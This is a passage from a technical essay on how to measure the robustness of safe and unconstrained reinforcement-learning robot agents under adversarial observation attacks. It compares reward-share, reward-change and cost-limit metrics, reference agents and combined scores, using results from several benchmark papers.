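| Within the limit | – | Whether *C*₁ ≤ κ |

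These measures can rank the same policies differently. The table shows three of the unconstrained HalfCheetah policies that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2021. The third combines three defences: training against a learned adversary (ATLA), a network with memory (LSTM), and a penalty like the one in SA-PPO.

| Policy | Natural reward | Lowest attack reward | Change | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
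| PPO | 7,117 | −660 | −7,777 | −9% |
| SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,028 | −604 | 83% |
| ATLA-PPO (LSTM) + SA Reg | 6,157 | 4,806 | −1,351 | 78% |

SA-PPO ranks first by change and by share, while the combined defence ranks first by level. The combined defence earns more than SA-PPO both with and without an attack, so it is the better choice for anyone choosing between the two on reward. Change and share can both favour a policy that does worse in every condition tested, because it had less reward to lose.

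Ranking methods by share produces fewer of these reversals than ranking them by change. The 2021 paper lists seven methods on each of four robots, which gives 84 pairs of methods. By our count, ranking by share reverses the order given by level in 5 of these pairs, and ranking by change reverses it in 16. On the other three robots, the combined defence comes first by all three measures.

The share of natural reward that an agent keeps under attack is hard to interpret when its reward under attack is negative. On Ant, plain PPO fell from 5,687 to −872, while an agent trained against an older, weaker attack fell from 3,469 to −672. The second agent lost less reward and ended with more, but its share is lower (−19%, compared with −15% for PPO; own calculation) because its natural reward was smaller.

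Level under attack is the right measure for someone who expects an attack in every episode. If attacks occur in only a fraction *p* of episodes, the expected reward is

(1 − *p*) × *R*₀ + *p* × *R*₁.

On HalfCheetah, plain PPO would earn more reward than the combined defence if attacks affected fewer than 15% of episodes (own calculation). Readers need both rewards, not just a share, to choose between plain PPO and the defence.

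Reporting the share is still reasonable. Natural reward depends on tuning and training time as well as on the defence, and a researcher may want to separate an agent's sensitivity to attacks from its general skill. A share also has no units, so it can be compared between robots with different reward scales. Comparing policies with the same natural reward separates sensitivity from skill more cleanly, because level, change and share then all give the same ranking (own inference). This is often impossible for a safe agent and an unconstrained one, since the safe agent's limit may rule out the higher reward.

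Measuring robustness by the change in cost under attack favours agents that were already unsafe. Under the MR attack on Ant-Run, the cost of SA-PPOL(MR) rose by 2.97, from 6.63 to 9.60, while the cost of ADV-PPOL(MC) rose from zero to 5.30. SA-PPOL(MR) looks more robust by this measure, although it exceeded the limit before the attack and ended with almost twice the cost of ADV-PPOL(MC). An unconstrained agent that already breaks the limit at nearly every step would look even more robust, because its cost could hardly rise.

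Comparing cost with the limit avoids this problem if the published cost counts the same violations as the limit does. Fan and colleagues trained a policy for a small physical robot and allowed it to break a speed limit in 5% of steps. Without an attack, it did so in 4.2% of steps. They report its cost as 9.0% because they also count steps in which the robot turned too fast. A reader who compared 9.0% with the limit of 5% would wrongly conclude that the policy exceeded its limit even without an attack.

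### Which agent sets the reference

Exclusion rules and normalised scores both compare a policy with a reference agent. In Liu and colleagues' 30% rule, the reference is PPOL-vanilla, a safe agent trained under the same cost limit as the others.

A rule that excludes policies earning less than 30% of a reference agent's reward could remove the safe policies and keep the unsafe ones if the reference agent is unconstrained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unconstrained agent earns 1,000 and the best policy within the safety limit earns 250. The cutoff is then 300, which excludes every policy that respects the limit and keeps only policies that break it. If the reference is instead an undefended safe agent that earns 240, the cutoff is 72, which excludes only policies that do very little of the task.

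A reward cutoff based on an unconstrained agent can also exclude some safe policies and keep others. On Ant-Circle, the undefended safe agent, PPOL-vanilla, earned a reward of 187, and ADV-PPOL(MC) earned 122. If an unconstrained agent earned 500, a 30% cutoff would be 150. That would exclude ADV-PPOL(MC), although it earned 65% as much as PPOL-vanilla (own calculation).

Unconstrained agents are more useful as a yardstick for combining results across tasks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) use them in this way in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced a set of tasks called Safety Gym. They divide each agent's reward by the reward of unconstrained PPO on the same task. For cost, they compare the amount by which each agent exceeds the limit with the amount by which PPO does:

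normalised violation = max(0, *C* − κ) / (*C* of PPO − κ).

A score of 0 means the agent stays within the limit, and a score of 1 means it exceeds the limit by as much as PPO does.

Dividing a safe agent's reward by an unconstrained agent's reward gives the least weight to tasks with the strictest limits when scores are averaged. In the invented task, the best safe policy has a normalised reward of 0.25. On a second task where the limit hardly matters, the best safe policy might score 0.95. A method that improves reward by 10% on both tasks would gain 0.025 on the first and 0.095 on the second, so the average would mostly reflect the second task (own calculation).

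The cost formula also needs a reference agent that breaks the limit. In the newer benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, unconstrained PPO didn't always do so. Without a special rule for tasks where the reference agent stays within the limit, the formula would divide by zero or by a negative number (own inference). In recent work, Gu and colleagues and Fan and colleagues avoid normalisation and plot episode rewards and costs separately for each task.

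For safe agents, it is better to report reward as the share of the task done, using the formula given earlier with a named safe policy as the reference. The reference should be a fixed policy or set of policies whose raw reward and cost appear in the paper, because the best known safe policy will change as methods improve. A paper can then report the unconstrained agent's reward separately to show how much the limit reduces reward (own inference).

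### Attacks that only lower reward

Most attacks from research on unconstrained agents try to lower reward or change actions, and they may do little harm to the safety of a safe agent. Liu and colleagues tested this on four tasks with an attack that minimises reward. The table shows the results for PPOL-vanilla, with its highest cost under the MC and MR attacks for comparison. We calculated the shares ourselves.

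| Task | Share of reward kept under the minimum-reward attack | Cost under that attack | Highest cost under MC or MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 88% | 0.00 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 76% | 0.00 | 79.0 |
| Ant-Run | 73% | 0.03 | 120.7 |
| Ant-Circle | 43% | 1.17 | 80.6 |

On Ant-Run, the minimum-reward attack reduced reward by 180, to 498, and cost by 1.2. An experimenter who ran only this attack would conclude that the agent loses about a quarter of its reward and remains safe. Under the maximum-reward (MR) attack, the same method has 121 violations per episode and a slightly higher reward than without an attack.

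The shares use the natural rewards implied by the published changes. These rewards differ from those in the paper's main table. On Ant-Run, for example, the implied reward is 678, compared with 703 in the main table. The two sets of results probably come from separate tests (own inference).

The low costs follow from how these tasks define reward. In Run, the robot earns reward for progress towards a distant target, so the easiest way to lower its reward is to slow it down. A slow robot doesn't break the speed limit. In Circle, the reward at each step is roughly the robot's speed around the centre divided by one plus its distance from the target circle, so keeping the robot slow or far from that circle also tends to keep it safe (own inference). Liu and colleagues explain the weakness of MAD in a similar way, saying that it lowers reward but may keep the robot away from dangerous areas.

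The minimum-reward attack also does not show which agents have a useful defence. Across the four tasks, the highest cost was 1.17 for PPOL-vanilla and 1.40 for the two ADV-PPOL methods, so the undefended agent looks slightly safer than the defended ones.

As on Car-Run under the MR attack, reward alone can hide a loss of safety, even when the attack is made stronger. Fan and colleagues attacked a safe policy in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and raised its cost from 0.01 to 11.93, while its reward fell by only 4%, from 256.5 to 246.7. On their Drone-Run task, a larger attack budget raised cost from 9 to 256 and reward from 829 to 964. Judged by reward alone, the drone would seem to cope better with stronger attacks. Each of these results comes from a single policy.

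Liu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it doesn't lower reward. They argue that a robot's operator can often monitor speed or progress easily, while violations may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. If a safe agent keeps most of its reward under attack, the attack may therefore be hard to detect.

The MR attack has the opposite weakness. If an unconstrained policy already earns the highest possible reward, no false observation can raise it, so the attacker does best by leaving the observations alone. A test that used only the MR attack would make such an agent look invulnerable. A comparison of safe and unconstrained agents should therefore run attacks that lower reward and attacks that raise cost on both kinds of agent (own inference).

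### Tests of both kinds of agent

*Robust Gymnasium*, the benchmark by Gu and colleagues, includes experiments with both kinds of agent, but they differ in almost every other respect.

| | Unconstrained agents | Safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | PPO and SAC | CRPO and PCRPO |
| Task | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
| Main disturbances | Random noise on observations or actions | Random noise on actions or on the cost reported to the agent |
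| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.1 or 0.15 | 0.15 or 0.3 |
| When the noise occurs | In training and testing, or in testing only | In training and testing |
| Seeds | 3 | 3 |
| Result | Reward falls quickly as noise increases, especially if the noise occurs only in testing | CRPO gets worse quickly, while PCRPO holds up better |

These results can't show whether safe agents are more or less robust than unconstrained ones. The same amount of noise can be mild for one robot and severe for another. The unconstrained agents did worst when tested with noise they hadn't encountered in training, and the safe agents weren't tested under that condition. Noise on the reported cost has no equivalent for an agent that ignores cost (own inference).

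An additional test added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the safe agents' observations during training, and both algorithms earned less reward. In the main tests, however, PCRPO did better with noise than without it. Gu and colleagues suggest that the right amount of disturbance in training may improve performance. With three seeds, chance is another plausible explanation.

Tomilin and colleagues ran unconstrained PPO and safe agents on the same tasks, with ten seeds each, but without attacks on observations. A direct test of robustness could add attacks to such a setup. It would train PPO and PPO-Lagrangian on one task with the same network, the same number of training steps and at least ten seeds each. It would then test every policy without an attack, under an attack that minimises reward, and under the MC and MR attacks, with the same budget for each attack (own inference).

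The MC attack needs an estimate of future cost, which standard PPO doesn't learn, so the experimenter would have to fit one separately for each unconstrained policy. The safe policies should also get new estimates from the same procedure, since worse estimates for one group would make that group look safer.

Attacking both safe and unconstrained agents could answer two questions. Comparing how much their reward and cost change would show whether training under a cost limit makes policies more sensitive to false observations, as long as neither group starts near the highest possible cost. Comparing the levels of reward and cost would show which agent to deploy. An unconstrained agent that exceeds the limit before the attack is already unfit to deploy, even if the attack barely changes its reward or cost.

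### Reward and cost side by side

The clearest format is a plot of reward against cost, with a line at the cost limit. Each policy has two points, one without an attack and one under attack. An arrow from the first to the second shows the change, and its tip shows the reward and cost under attack. An appendix can list the same numbers.

The reward and cost of each plotted point must come from the same attack. On Ant-Run, PPOL-vanilla's lowest reward in these tests was 498, under the minimum-reward attack, and its highest cost was 121, under the MR attack. A point with a reward of 498 and a cost of 121 would show a result that no attack produced. If one attack gives the lowest reward and another gives the highest cost, the plot needs a point for each.

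Reporting cost alongside reward also helps explain a low reward, since a policy that looks worse on reward alone may have a lower cost. Fan and colleagues tested Car-Run policies trained with FOCOPS, another safe algorithm. These policies drove more slowly than the standard safe policy and earned 7% to 15% less reward without an attack (own calculation), but their cost stayed at zero at attack budgets up to 0.10. At a budget of 0.20, their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the standard policy.

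A single score has some advantages. Software that tunes a method automatically needs one number to optimise, and a planned statistical test is simpler with one outcome than with two. Readers who see two columns may weigh them differently without realising it, whereas a formula makes the weights explicit.

Quantities with the same unit are fairly easy to combine. For their physical robot, Fan and colleagues add the steps with a violation to the steps the robot missed after leaving the track, then divide by the planned 300 steps. Leaving the track early therefore can't improve the score. Their attack raised this figure from 9.0% to 65.2%.

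Reward and cost have no common unit, so a combined score such as *R* − λ*C* needs a weight λ that sets how much reward to subtract for each violation. The table compares PPOL-vanilla with ADV-PPOL(MR) under the MR attack. The last column gives the λ at which the two methods score equally, and ADV-PPOL(MR) scores higher at any larger λ (own calculation).

| Task | Extra reward of PPOL-vanilla | Extra cost of PPOL-vanilla | Price at which they tie |
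|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 15 | 88 | 0.17 |
| Ant-Run | 36 | 119 | 0.30 |
| Car-Run | 73 | 184 | 0.40 |
| Ant-Circle | 104 | 78 | 1.33 |
| Drone-Run | 117 | 72 | 1.61 |

On the sixth task, Drone-Circle, ADV-PPOL(MR) has more reward and less cost than PPOL-vanilla. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 per unit of cost, PPOL-vanilla ranks higher on five of the six tasks, and with λ = 2 it ranks higher on none. The ranking therefore depends on λ, even though PPOL-vanilla exceeds the cost limit on all six tasks. Training doesn't provide a natural value for λ either, because PPO-Lagrangian keeps adjusting its penalty as it learns.

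A score based on the cost limit doesn't need a weight for trading reward against cost. It equals the policy's reward under attack if its highest cost under attack is within the limit, and zero otherwise. An unconstrained agent that breaks the limit therefore scores zero however much reward it earns. But the score can't rank methods on a task where they all break the limit. Applied to the averages on Ant-Circle, it gives zero to every method except the two collapsed ones, which come first with a reward of about 0.6. A paper that uses a single score should therefore print each policy's reward and cost next to it (own inference).
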